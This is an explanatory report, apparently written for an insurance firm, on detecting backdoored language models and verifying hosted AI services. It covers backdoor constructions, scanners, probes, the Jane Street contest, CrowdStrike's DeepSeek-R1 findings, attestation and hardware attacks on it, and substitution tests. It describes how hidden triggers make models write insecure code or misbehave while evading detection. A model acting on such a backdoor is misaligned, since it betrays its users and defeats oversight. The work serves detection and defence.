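In practice the search can be easier, because many backdoors also respond to something close to the trigger. In the Microsoft paper *The Trigger in the Haystack* (2026), Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues planted a five-token trigger in several models and then tried random parts of it. In the smallest model, a single token from the trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that quite different words could also activate a backdoor.

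An attacker may be able to prevent this. The language-switching backdoors in Souly and colleagues' experiments were mostly not activated by strings that only resembled the trigger. A trigger need not be a single string, so the figure of 10<sup>15</sup> covers only one type of backdoor. *You Are the Trigger* (2026) lists earlier attacks in which the trigger was a set of short strings scattered through a conversation, or the act of fine-tuning the model.

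The firm could instead test the model on real claims and count the bad answers. If the model gives a bad answer to a fraction *p* of claims, the chance that *n* test answers are all good is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3/*n*. After 3,000 good answers in a row, the firm can therefore be 95 percent confident that fewer than about one in 1,000 answers will be bad.

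This holds only if future claims resemble the ones in the test. Somebody who knows a backdoor's trigger can put it in a claim on purpose, and the test doesn't show what the model would then do. Testing three million ordinary claims instead of 3,000 would not reveal a backdoor that such claims never set off.

### The 2022 theorem on undetectable backdoors

There is a mathematical limit to what any test can guarantee, though a cleverer test might do better. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that some backdoors are practically impossible to detect. Their proofs concern classifiers, which sort inputs into categories. Their example is a bank that pays an outside company to train a loan-approval model.

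The company gives the bank a classifier *h*′ and keeps a secret key. The company can use the key to change any application *x* slightly, perhaps in the last digits of the requested amount, so that the altered application *x*′ receives the opposite decision. The backdoor is undetectable if no efficient procedure without the key can tell *h*′ from an honestly trained classifier *h*. A procedure is efficient if its running time grows at most polynomially with the size of the model.

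One construction uses digital signatures and works for any classifier. The company adds a check that treats a few unimportant digits of the application as a signature on the rest, and flips the decision if the signature is valid. The company can sign any application because it has the private key. The bank would have to forge a signature to find even one application on which the altered classifier differs from the original. The proof of this assumes that secure signatures exist and that the bank can only send applications and see decisions. If the bank had the weights, it might notice the part that checks signatures.

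A more demanding backdoor construction remains hidden even from someone who has all the weights and the training data. It applies to a simple learning method called random Fourier features, which starts by drawing a large set of random numbers. The attacker draws them with a secret pattern and then trains honestly on the real data. Finding the pattern would mean solving a problem called continuous learning with errors. Mathematicians believe this is infeasible, though nobody has proved it, because the problem is at least as hard as certain problems that modern encryption relies on.

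This second proof doesn't cover the firm's model. It applies to single-layer networks whose weights come from a known random distribution, while a language model has many layers and its weights follow no simple formula (*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, 2026). *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extended the idea to language models, using a powerful method for scrambling programs. According to *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (2026), the scrambling is far from practical, and the 2024 proof requires honest developers to scramble their models too.

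Goldwasser and colleagues conclude that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must assume the risk of a backdoor. The warning is fair, since a clean scan can't guarantee that a model has no backdoor. But some real backdoors may be easier to find. The researchers think that planting a backdoor through poisoned data would probably leave detectable traces, which a scanner can look for.

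### Microsoft's scanner

Bullwinkel and colleagues built a scanner for open-weight models that needs no examples of the trigger. It relies on the fact that models memorize parts of their training data, and that backdoored models seem to memorize the poisoned examples especially well. The scanner works in four steps:

1. It gives the model only the marker that normally comes before a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings, and the output often includes poisoned examples with the trigger in them.
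2. It searches this output for strings that keep recurring, with a technique that biologists use on DNA.
3. It puts each recurring string in front of a few simple questions and gives it a score. A string scores well if the model processes it almost separately from the question, if the answer becomes less random, and if the answer differs from the usual one.
4. It tries the ten best strings on more questions and raises an alarm if one of them changes the model's behaviour sharply.

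The researchers tested it on 47 backdoored models, 45 of which they had made themselves, and 13 clean ones. The models had between 270 million and 14 billion weights.

| Hidden behaviour | Models | Alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Repeats a fixed hostile sentence | 41 | 36 (88%) |
| Writes insecure code | 6 | 5 (83%) |
| None | 13 | 0 |

These are good results for a difficult problem, but the test was small. It included only 13 clean models, so the actual false-alarm rate could be as high as about 20 percent. Most of the missed backdoors were in models whose trigger did not make it into the list of recurring strings or the ten best candidates.

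The last step also depends on knowing what kind of misbehaviour to measure. The researchers used one score for repeated sentences and another for insecure code. Detecting a backdoor that made the firm's model approve false claims in different words each time would probably require a new score. Microsoft acknowledges that the scanner works best when the trigger always produces the same response, and that it may miss other kinds of backdoor.

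*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested whether a backdoor would leak in the same way if its trigger were an obsessive way of talking about fictional series such as Harry Potter, rather than a fixed string. Only one of 512 samples from the model was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have activated it. The test used one setting, while Microsoft's scanner uses 510, so it isn't a full trial of the scanner. Still, it suggests that a trigger based on meaning or style leaks much less than an odd string does.

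The scanner runs the model without training it, so it needs a moderate amount of computing power. The firm would need a machine-learning engineer to set it up and interpret the results. The firm can't scan the hosted model because it has no access to the weights.

### Looking at a model's internal activity

While a model processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. A backdoor that changes the answer must also change some activations, so researchers have tried to detect backdoors by examining activations.

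A probe is a simple formula that multiplies each activation by a fixed number and adds up the results. Anthropic researchers showed in 2024 that a probe could detect when their sleeper agents were about to misbehave, even though they had built it without using the trigger. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) reports that the probe's AUROC was over 99 percent, which means it scores a random triggered input higher than a random ordinary one more than 99 times in 100. *LLM Forensics* (2026) used a related method to separate triggered inputs from ordinary ones almost perfectly, in models whose triggers the researchers already knew.

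Such a probe raises an alarm only when somebody enters the trigger. It could be useful as a monitor while the firm processes claims, but the firm can't use it to find out before installation whether the model has a trigger.

Working out an unknown trigger from the activations is much harder. Qin, Hua and colleagues tried it for triggers based on meaning, such as a particular year, assuming the searcher already knew the harmful behaviour. Their methods worked on simple artificial backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

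In *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues made a few hundred backdoored models for a similar test. Their best method recovered the trigger 42 percent of the time. A standard method, which adjusts a prompt step by step until the model misbehaves, never recovered the trigger. It found other prompts that made the model misbehave, but it might find such prompts in a clean model too.

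They argue that nobody can find a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wanted. Every model has countless harmless behaviours that resemble backdoors, such as replying in Spanish when a prompt starts with an instruction to do so, and a search for any unusual response would turn up all of these. Microsoft's scanner found backdoors without being told the trigger or the target, but its scores were suited to the two behaviours the researchers had planted, so it contradicts the argument less than it seems to. The insurance firm can at least list the behaviours that would hurt it most, such as approving false claims or revealing medical details, and have someone search for those.

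### A public contest to find backdoors

In February 2026 the trading firm Jane Street invited the public to find backdoors it had planted in three versions of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion weights. It also provided a much smaller model to practise on. The contestants knew that every model had a backdoor, while a real customer wouldn't know whether there was one to find.

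*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, relays the official results. About 15 people found the backdoor in the practice model, and three fully identified the one in the first large model. Nobody fully identified the backdoors in the other two large models.

The first large model responded to a grid of dots and letter Os by calculating the next step of the Game of Life, a simple simulation. *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs* describes how one contestant found this after weeks of trying prompts and studying activations. On the last day, the contestant subtracted the weights of the public DeepSeek-V3 from those of the contest model and looked for tokens connected with the differences. Many of these tokens contained an O or a dot. The contestant gave the list to Google's Gemini model, which soon suggested the right kind of prompt.

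Other contestants found convincing triggers that Jane Street had not planted. One of them, tushard, discovered that the first model wrote a less secure login program if its instructions began by saying the year was 2025, but not if they said 2026. This looked just like a known type of backdoor. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, describes a long nonsense string that made the same model repeat the letters ODE, and control tests that seemed to confirm the string was a trigger. Microsoft's approach and Anthropic's probes had not helped zxsimon with the practice model.

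Comparing weights is promising when the firm's model is a fine-tuned version of a public one. An engineer can subtract the original weights and examine only what changed, much as a programmer reads only the changed lines of an update. However, honest fine-tuning also changes weights, and the comparison won't show a backdoor that was already in the original. If the firm uses a model directly from its original developer, there is usually no clean version to compare it with.

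### DeepSeek-R1 and politically sensitive words

The most widely discussed evidence of a trigger in a real model comes from *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025), by the American security company CrowdStrike. It tested DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. CrowdStrike ran the weights itself, so filters on DeepSeek's website could not have affected the results.

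The researchers wrote 50 programming tasks and combined each with 121 descriptions of the customer that were irrelevant to the task, such as "a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan". They sent every combination to each model five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another AI model then judged how secure the resulting code was.

When the instructions didn't say what the code was for, 19 percent of DeepSeek-R1's answers had severe security flaws. When they said it was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, 27.2 percent did. CrowdStrike calls this an increase of almost 50 percent, but it is closer to 43 percent, or about 8 percentage points. Mentioning the Uyghurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China, or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China, also led to significantly less secure code.

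The figure for Tibet comes from 250 answers, of which 68 had severe flaws. If the baseline also comes from 250 answers, about 48 of them had severe flaws. With samples of this size, the true difference could plausibly be from about 1 to 16 percentage points. The range is probably wider, because each task was answered five times and answers to the same task tend to be alike. A repeat test would need roughly 400 answers in each group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of this size.

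About six of the 121 descriptions would pass the usual test of significance by chance. But chance results would not be concentrated in subjects that the Chinese government censors, so the overall pattern is more convincing than the Tibet figure alone. The judge is another source of error. It agreed with a human about whether code was vulnerable in 91 percent of a sample of 85 answers, and political words in the code might have affected its judgments.

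In one case, DeepSeek-R1 was asked for a website for a Uyghur community and produced a working application with an administrator's page that anyone could open. A similar request for a football fan club led to much less severe flaws. The model also refused 45 percent of requests to write code for Falun Gong, sometimes after writing a detailed plan for it.

A deliberate backdoor would explain why the affected groups are ones that the Chinese state regards as hostile, but it would be poor sabotage. An attacker would presumably want a flaw that appeared reliably and was hard to see. Most of the code for Tibet had no severe flaw, some of the bad code didn't run, and the frequent refusals would draw attention to the problem.

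CrowdStrike thinks DeepSeek is unlikely to have deliberately trained the model to write insecure code. Chinese rules require AI services to uphold "core socialist values", and DeepSeek may have trained the model to respond negatively to certain subjects. Those negative responses could then have carried over to the model's code. A 2025 study found a similar side effect, known as emergent misalignment, in which models trained on insecure code began to give hostile answers to unrelated questions.

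A side effect of censorship training is the better explanation on this evidence, but CrowdStrike says it doesn't have enough information to determine the cause. A useful test would be to run the same prompts on R1 1776, a version of DeepSeek-R1 that the American company Perplexity trained further in 2025 to remove the censorship. If the extra flaws disappeared, censorship training would be a more likely cause, although Perplexity's training might also have weakened a deliberate backdoor.

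CrowdStrike reports how often two Western models wrote vulnerable code without the political words in the prompt, but not how often they did with those words, so its results don't show whether those models react as R1 does. A smaller model that DeepSeek made by training Meta's Llama on R1's answers often showed an even stronger bias than R1, which suggests that a model built on a Western one could behave the same way. CrowdStrike warns that any model might react similarly to its own set of words.

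The insurance firm can use the same method without knowing the cause. It could take 400 old claims, change one irrelevant detail in each, such as the claimant's nationality or employer, and compare the model's decisions before and after the change. An ordinary programmer could set this up in a few days. The test would reveal broad biases related to the details the firm thought to vary, but not a trigger that nobody thought of.

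### What US government assessments measure

A customer might hope that a government has already done the search. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, tests important new models from China. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) examined what was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out in June 2026. It measured four things:

- general ability in mathematics, science and programming
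- skill at finding and exploiting security flaws
- resistance to hijacking, in which an email or document contains instructions that trick the model into working for an attacker
- willingness to answer dangerous requests, for example about biology or hacking.

The hijacking test is the most relevant to the insurance firm, because a claimant could hide instructions in a claim. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks, and none succeeded. Attacks that an automated system developed specifically for GLM-5.2 succeeded more often. But hijacking exploits a weakness that any model may have, and resistance to it is only weak evidence that nobody trained a secret trigger into the model.

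Neither the assessment nor CAISI's evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, has a section on hidden triggers. The CAISI evaluation measured ability and censorship, and found that the model agreed with about 26 percent of the Chinese Communist Party's talking points when asked in Chinese and 7 percent in English. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) covered only the newer model's hacking ability.

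These reports help a customer judge how capable a model is and how easily people can misuse it. They do not show whether a model has a backdoor, and their criticisms of Chinese models are not evidence of one.

### What the training data and code would add

A few developers of open-weight models publish their training data and the full training process. The Allen Institute for AI, an American non-profit, does so for its OLMo models. Researchers can search the data for strange documents, and if a scanner suggests a possible trigger, they can check whether and where it occurs in the data.

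Hughes and colleagues consider training data easy to check for backdoors, so they expect an attacker to delete the poisoned examples before anyone looks. Checking may be harder if the searcher doesn't know the trigger. In the largest model that Souly and colleagues trained, only about one token in 620,000 came from a poisoned document. They also mention a 2025 attack that taught a model to respond to a secret prompt without including that prompt in the training data.

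To check whether the published data is complete, someone would have to retrain the model, much as a programmer rebuilds a package from source. Retraining is far more expensive. DeepSeek put the cost of DeepSeek-V3's final training run at about $5.6 million. The retrained model would probably not match the original exactly, because large groups of chips add numbers in a varying order and the tiny rounding differences build up. Researchers would have to compare how the two models behave, so they would again face the problem of finding the trigger.

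Even complete and genuine training data would not expose the hidden pattern that Goldwasser and colleagues described, because their attacker tampers only with the random numbers used in training. The researchers suggest that the customer could supply those numbers, or that the developer could prove mathematically that it had drawn them fairly and followed the agreed procedure. Such proofs take much more computing than the training. They also help only when the customer has specified the procedure in advance, which no one who downloads a finished model has done.

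Publishing intermediate versions of a model would be cheaper and still useful. If DeepSeek released versions of R1 before and after each stage of training, researchers could run CrowdStrike's prompts on all of them and see which stage introduced the extra flaws. The training examples from that stage might show whether anybody had taught the model to write worse code for Tibet.

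## Checking an AI service that runs on the provider's computers

The insurance firm sends its harder questions to a hosted model, so it has no file to hash, scan or rebuild. The provider could publish source code and run something else, or run the published code at first and change it later. It could also change the software for only one customer, perhaps under a secret legal order, and other customers would not notice.

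Testing a model's published weights doesn't establish how a hosted version will behave, because the provider can add its own instructions or filters, or send some requests to another model. When CAISI assessed GLM-5.2, it downloaded the weights and ran them on its own servers, and did not test the service that the developer, Z.ai, sells. It warned that hosted versions might give different results, especially on security and safeguards.

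A customer can get evidence from the provider's hardware, if the provider has set it up for this, or from the answers themselves.

### Remote attestation

Remote attestation is a signed report from a computer's processor about the software the computer has started. It differs from a provenance attestation, which records how somebody built a package. The details vary between chips, but the usual steps are:

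1. The chip maker puts a private key in each processor and issues a certificate for the matching public key.
2. When the server starts, the processor calculates a hash of the software, which engineers call a measurement.
3. The customer's program asks for a report. The processor signs the measurement, together with a key for encrypting messages to that server.
4. The customer's program checks the signature and certificate, then looks for the measurement on a public list of approved versions.
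5. If the measurement is on the list, the program encrypts the data with the server's key and sends it. Otherwise it sends nothing.

The check runs automatically and takes very little time, but setting it up probably takes days or weeks and requires an engineer who knows the particular chips.

An attestation report would be little use if the server's operator could read or change the memory afterwards. Attestation therefore usually comes with a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose memory the processor encrypts. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) explains that this can keep even the cloud provider from seeing what a customer is computing.

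### Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Apple's system for AI requests that are too demanding for an iPhone, iPad or Mac is the most fully documented example. According to Apple's *Private Cloud Compute*, the user's device encrypts each request only for servers whose software measurements appear in a public log. Apple can add entries to this log but can't remove one without detection. If Apple made a special version of the server software to spy on one person, that person's device wouldn't send requests to it unless Apple listed it in the log.

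Apple also tries to prevent an attacker who has tampered with a server from steering a particular person's requests to it. Another company relays the requests and hides the phone's internet address, and the system that assigns servers doesn't learn who is asking.

| Part of the system | What outsiders can examine |
|---|---|
| Log | The measurement of every version in use |
| Compiled software | All of it, at most 90 days after the version enters the log |
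| Source code | Some components that matter most for security |
| Server | A simulated one that runs on a Mac |

A harmful version could therefore run for up to three months before outsiders could examine it, although the log would preserve its measurement. Reading compiled software also takes specialists. According to SecurityWeek, Apple offers them $50,000 to $1 million for finding serious flaws, and has published source code that includes the programs that check the servers' reports.

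In June 2026 Apple began extending the system to Google's data centres, with chips from Intel, Nvidia and Google. Apple promises in *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* that the attestation of components that could leak users' data will depend on at least two independent vendors, so a flaw in one vendor's chip should not be enough to forge a report. Apple said it would phase in the full protections over the summer.

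### What the customer still has to trust

Whoever controls the signing keys can sign a false measurement. Apple makes the chips in its servers, runs the servers, and writes both their software and the phone software that checks them. Trail of Bits, a security consultancy, points out in *PCC* (2024) that Apple effectively owns the attestation keys, which limits what users can conclude. The system protects users better against an intruder or a dishonest employee than against Apple itself.

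Attestation shows which software is running, but not whether that software is trustworthy. Someone still has to read the source code and use a reproducible build to check that it matches the measurement. If the measurement covers the model's weights, the customer can tell that the provider hasn't swapped them, but the weights could still contain a backdoor.

The report may not come from the computer that receives the data. *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (SC Media, July 2026) described research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, which found that an attacker could let a customer check a genuine server and then divert the connection to a compromised one. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this. The flaw affected the system that Meta uses for AI features in WhatsApp.

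### Attacks on the protected hardware

In October 2025, researchers announced TEE.fail, an attack that uses a small device placed between a server's memory and its motherboard. The attacker also needs control of the operating system. The attack worked against current protections from Intel and AMD. SecurityWeek reports that it also broke Nvidia's attestation, because that relies on Intel's and AMD's protected machines.

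Neither Intel nor AMD treated this as a flaw to fix. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) repeats that the product is not meant to resist such physical attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) gives the same reason for planning no countermeasures.

In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) described a stronger physical attack, which uses a device with $159 worth of parts to make a server's memory silently ignore new data. On Intel's system, the researchers used the device to give a machine they controlled the measurement of a trusted one, so their machine passed attestation. The attacker must already control the server's software, but needs only one brief visit to install the device. The possible attackers the researchers name are data-centre staff, people who handle the hardware in transit, and governments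 that compel access.

Other attacks don't need such a device on the memory. In April 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich disclosed an attack on AMD's system that a malicious cloud operator could carry out entirely in software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections*. The attack could also forge attestation reports. In November, an ETH Zurich team that included some of the same researchers published Mior, an attack that needs control of the server's basic software and a device such as a graphics card. They used it to read and change a protected machine's memory in all 1,000 attempts. The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026) reports that AMD had listed new chip firmware for Mior, dated August, and planned to give server makers another update in December.

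Chip makers fix flaws like Mior but don't promise to stop physical attacks. That is a problem for a customer who wants protection from the provider, since the provider or its cloud company has physical access to the machines. Attestation still makes misconduct harder, because an operator has to break the hardware's protections instead of installing different software. Attestation reports normally include the chip's firmware version, so the firm's program can refuse servers that lack the latest fixes.

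### Comparing the answers with a trusted copy

Most hosted models come with no attestation that customers can check. Customers can instead test whether the answers look like the advertised model's. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) lists what a provider might substitute, including a smaller model from the same family, a modified version of the advertised model, and a model from another family. Substituting a cheaper model saves the provider money, and it is harder to detect when the provider does it for only one request in ten.

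Mei, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *API-TAIL*, developed a test for open-weight models. The customer runs a trusted copy of the weights and calculates how likely the copy would have been to write each of the service's answers. A token to which the copy gave a probability of one in two is unsurprising, while one with a probability of one in 10,000 is very surprising. The surprise of a token with probability *p* is −log *p*, and the score for an answer is

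(total surprise − surprise expected from the copy) ÷ standard deviation.

An answer that scores above 3 counts as odd. Honest providers can change how randomly a model writes, which changes how surprising all its answers are. The test therefore adjusts the copy's randomness to fit the whole batch before it counts the odd answers.

For ordinary, fairly long answers from the model Qwen3.8-27B, the test raises an alarm if more than five of 200 answers are odd. Suppose 1 percent of the real model's answers are odd, a figure invented for this example, and a dishonest provider uses another model for 10 percent of requests.

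| Service | Odd answers expected in 200 | Chance of an alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Honest | 2 | 1.6% |
| Substitute very different: 40% of its answers are odd | 9.8 | 93% |
| Substitute similar: 10% of its answers are odd | 3.8 | 18% |

In the second row, the other model writes roughly 20 of the 200 answers. Eight of those are odd, and the real model's 180 answers add another 1.8 odd ones.

### How well the tests work

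A test's power is the probability that it catches a dishonest service. The next table gives the power measured with 200 long answers when the provider claims to run Qwen3.8-27B but sends some requests to another model.

| Substitute | 5% of requests | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, from another family | 94% | 100% | 100% |
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a related model | 74% | 100% | 100% |
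| Qwen3.6-27B, the previous version, from an outside provider | 19% | 69% | 98% |
| Qwen3.6-27B from its developer's platform | 0% | 0% | 7% |

Doubling the number of answers raised the test's power against the outside provider's version from 69 to 93 percent, but did not raise it against the version in the last row. A test that finds no difference is therefore good evidence that the provider has not substituted a very different version, but weak evidence that it has not substituted a similar one.

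None of 26 ordinary honest services set off an alarm in more than 6.9 percent of tests. But one service that openly adds its own instructions to every request set one off in 79 percent of tests with short answers and 99 percent with long ones. So a firm that gets an alarm should ask the provider for an explanation before accusing it of fraud.

*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) proposes a test that ranks each of the service's answers among answers from the trusted copy. If both run the same model, every rank should be equally likely. The test was better than earlier ones at detecting a compressed version of a Gemma model. But when Mei and colleagues adapted it to tolerate honest differences between providers, it had no power to detect 10 percent substitution with 200 short answers. They were comparing it with their own method, and their version differs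 from the original, so the result doesn't show that the 2025 test fails in the conditions it was designed for.

### Why quantisation complicates the comparison

Quantisation means storing a model's weights at lower precision. A model with 27 billion weights takes about 54 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight and 13.5 gigabytes at 4 bits, so it runs on cheaper hardware. But a 4-bit number can have only 16 different values, and rounding the weights to those values changes some of the model's answers.

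Whether serving a model at lower precision counts as substitution depends on what the provider promised. CAISI tested an 8-bit version of GLM-5.2 because Z.ai seemed to serve that version, and found no significant loss of performance. A customer who compares an honest 8-bit service with a 16-bit copy may get a false alarm. A test that allows for lower precision, as Mei and colleagues' test does, may miss a provider that charges for 16 bits and delivers 4. Their test almost never flagged the 4-bit Qwen services. With long answers from 4-bit Gemma services, the alarm rate ranged from 2 to 53 percent, though some of those services also had other unusual settings.

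*IMMACULATE* (2026) found that quantisation is harder to detect than the use of a different model. Its method uses verifiable computation, in which a provider supplies mathematical proof that it did a calculation as agreed. With a false-alarm rate of one in 100,000 requests, the method detected 1.3 to 10.3 percent of individual requests that used 8-bit weights, compared with 42 to 99 percent of those that used another model.

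*Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) gives a formula for the number of requests a customer must check:

*m* = ln(1/*δ*) ÷ (*εq*)

Here *δ* is the acceptable chance of missing the substitution, *ε* is the share of requests affected, and *q* is the chance of detecting each affected request. With *δ* = 0.05 and the lowest detection rate for 8-bit weights, the customer would need about 230 requests if the provider always used those weights, and about 2,300 if it used them for one request in ten. At the lowest detection rate for substituting another model, the customer would need about 7 and 71 requests, respectively.

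### What the insurance firm can find out

The hosted model the firm uses is closed, so the firm has no trusted copy to compare it with. If it buys access through a reseller, it can still compare the reseller's answers with those from the developer's own service, which is worth doing because resellers may misstate which model they provide. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) identified 17 unofficial resellers whose services researchers had used in 187 academic papers. The study examined three closely and found evidence consistent with false claims about the model in some of their services.

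If the firm buys directly from the developer, a programmer can save a few hundred invented claims, send them every month and compare the decisions. Setting this up might take a day or two. The comparison can reveal that the service has changed, but not why. It also can't detect dishonesty that was there from the beginning, because the service would look stable.

The firm could get better evidence by moving this work to a hosted open-weight model. Mei and colleagues' test then costs less than 16 cents in fees and takes two to eight minutes on a powerful graphics chip, though a machine-learning engineer has to set it up. The firm should mix the test questions with its normal requests, because a provider that recognises a test can use the right model just for those questions. None of this would reveal a change that affects only claims containing a secret trigger.

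| What the firm wants to know | Evidence for an ordinary closed service | What better evidence requires |
|---|---|---|
| Which model is answering? | Contract and the provider's word | An open-weight model to compare, or attestation that covers the weights |
| Has the service changed? | Repeated test claims; notices from the provider | Attestation and a public log |
| Does the firm get the same software as everyone else? | Audit | A public log that every customer's program checks |
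| Does the provider keep or read the claims? | Contract and audit | Attested software that outsiders have examined |

The contract can name the model version and its precision, require notice of changes, forbid the provider from sending requests to other models, and limit how long it keeps the claims. An independent auditor can examine access records and interview staff, which the firm cannot do through the service. But auditors usually check samples from a past period, so the provider could change something after they leave. The provider's reputation gives it a reason to behave well only if somebody would notice when it didn't. The firm could not tell from the model's answer that an employee had secretly copied a medical claim, because the copying would not change the answer.

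## Deciding what to accept and limiting the damage

None of these checks can prove that the insurance firm's gateway, open-weight model or hosted model is trustworthy. The firm still has to decide what to accept, and one rule would be to refuse software from certain countries. Some governments already use this rule, which takes minutes to apply and needs no technical skill.

### The Kaspersky ban

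In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned Kaspersky from selling its antivirus software to American customers or updating it for them. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Final Determination* (2024), which gives the department's reasons, mentions only backdoors that "may exist" and doesn't claim that anybody had found one.

The department based its argument on who controls Kaspersky and what its software can access. Kaspersky's founder and majority owner lives in Russia, a Russian company holds the rights to the software, and Russian law obliges Kaspersky to help the FSB. Kaspersky did not dispute that obligation. Antivirus software works in the operating system's kernel, so it can access everything on the machine. Kaspersky's staff could use an update to install malware or send a customer's files to Russia.

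They could also do harm by withholding updates. If certain customers didn't get the updates needed to detect new malware, they would be open to attack even with no harmful code on their machines, and nobody would find the problem by reading the source.

Kaspersky offered to change its American staffing and operations and proposed technical safeguards. The bureau replied that employees in Russia would still have access and that the company's leaders could change its internal rules at any time. The bureau's decision did not depend on how well the product caught viruses. Kaspersky said its staff in Russia could not link the data they saw to individual people, and it publicly blamed the ban on the geopolitical climate and theoretical concerns.

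The same reasoning gives different results for other kinds of product:

| Question | Kaspersky's antivirus | Chinese open-weight model on the firm's own server | Chinese model as a service run from China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can a foreign government put pressure on the developer? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| What can the product reach? | Everything on the machine | Only what the firm connects to it | All the text the firm sends |
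| Can the developer change it later? | Yes, many times a day | No | Yes, at any time |

The argument applies well to a hosted service but much less well to a downloaded model. With a downloaded model, the main remaining danger is behaviour that somebody trained into the weights before the download. The developer could trigger that behaviour without access to the firm's server, because anyone who knew the trigger could put it in a claim.

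### Chinese models after Kimi K3

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion weights. It scored near the top of the usual rankings and was much cheaper than comparable models. *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026) reported that American officials were considering purchasing limits and security warnings that would discourage companies from using Chinese models without banning them. By September, Washington had debated a ban and decided against it, according to Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026).

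Just Security's *Regulate, Don’t Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposes testing every model for safety, whatever its origin, and allowing those that pass onto the market. An article on the same site, *Test, Standardize, Restrict*, proposes public tests first and then restrictions on Chinese models in particular. It lists backdoors among the things testers can measure, which is too optimistic because no existing method can rule them out. Just Security also points out that, according to Microsoft's documentation, the company hasn't evaluated the Chinese open-weight models in its catalogue and leaves that to the customer. A model's presence in a big American company's catalogue is therefore poor evidence that anyone there has tested it.

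On 20 November the House Homeland Security Committee and the House Select Committee on China published a joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*. They had questioned Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Chinese models made up 41 percent of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models, according to Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). Free downloads leave no sales record, so it is hard to find out who uses these models.

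The most important finding for the insurance firm is that the behaviour and security of Chinese models "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is consistent with the research on hidden triggers, although that applies to models from any country. The committees cite a finding that some Chinese models write less secure code when a prompt mentions politically sensitive subjects, but nobody has established why.

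Much of the rest concerns national policy more than the risk to a customer. For example, the committees warn that somebody could remove most of the safeguards from a model by the Chinese company Zhipu for about $4,400. A hacker can do that whether or not an insurer uses the same model to sort claims.

The recommendation to "Know What Is Running" is good advice for any customer. Anysphere built Composer 2, a model it sells under its own name, on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot. *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (IANS, 2026) recounts that this became public only after an independent developer identified the underlying model. A firm that strictly banned Chinese models could have been using one without knowing it.

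The committees propose keeping Chinese models out of federal systems and contract work, with narrow exceptions, and out of high-risk functions in critical infrastructure. As of November, the US government had taken no general action against Chinese AI companies, though it was considering a rule that would make American firms disclose their use of Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026)). A US government website had used an Alibaba model to search proposed regulations.

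Some narrower limits already apply. The US defence authorization law for 2026 requires the Defense Department to keep DeepSeek's models off its systems. Australia, Taiwan and several US states told public employees in early 2025 not to use DeepSeek on government devices. The 2025 rules mainly addressed DeepSeek's app, which sends users' text to China, unlike a copy of the weights on a local server.

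### Objections to choosing by country

Although the House committees criticize Chinese models, they concluded that running the models in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending users' data to China. Airbnb runs its versions of Qwen through American providers, and the publisher Thomson Reuters runs a substantially retrained version on its own systems.

As of August 2026, nobody had publicly documented a backdoor in a major Chinese model, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026), which relays an article from the magazine *Rest of World*. Testers could easily miss a backdoor in either a Chinese or an American model, so the lack of good tests doesn't by itself count against Chinese developers. The case against them depends on the Chinese government's power over them and on what that government might want.

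Restrictions would also help American AI companies, which compete with these models. On the day of their report, the committees' chairmen asked President Trump to give American open-weight developers access to federal computers and have government agencies use their products (The Jerusalem Post's *US Republicans urge Donald Trump to boost AI to counter China models*). Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash* (2026) calls the inquiry politically driven and predicts higher costs for American companies, but Global Times is a Chinese state newspaper with its own interest in the matter. A warning that serves someone's business can still be right, but the insurance firm should ask for evidence that doesn't come from a competitor.

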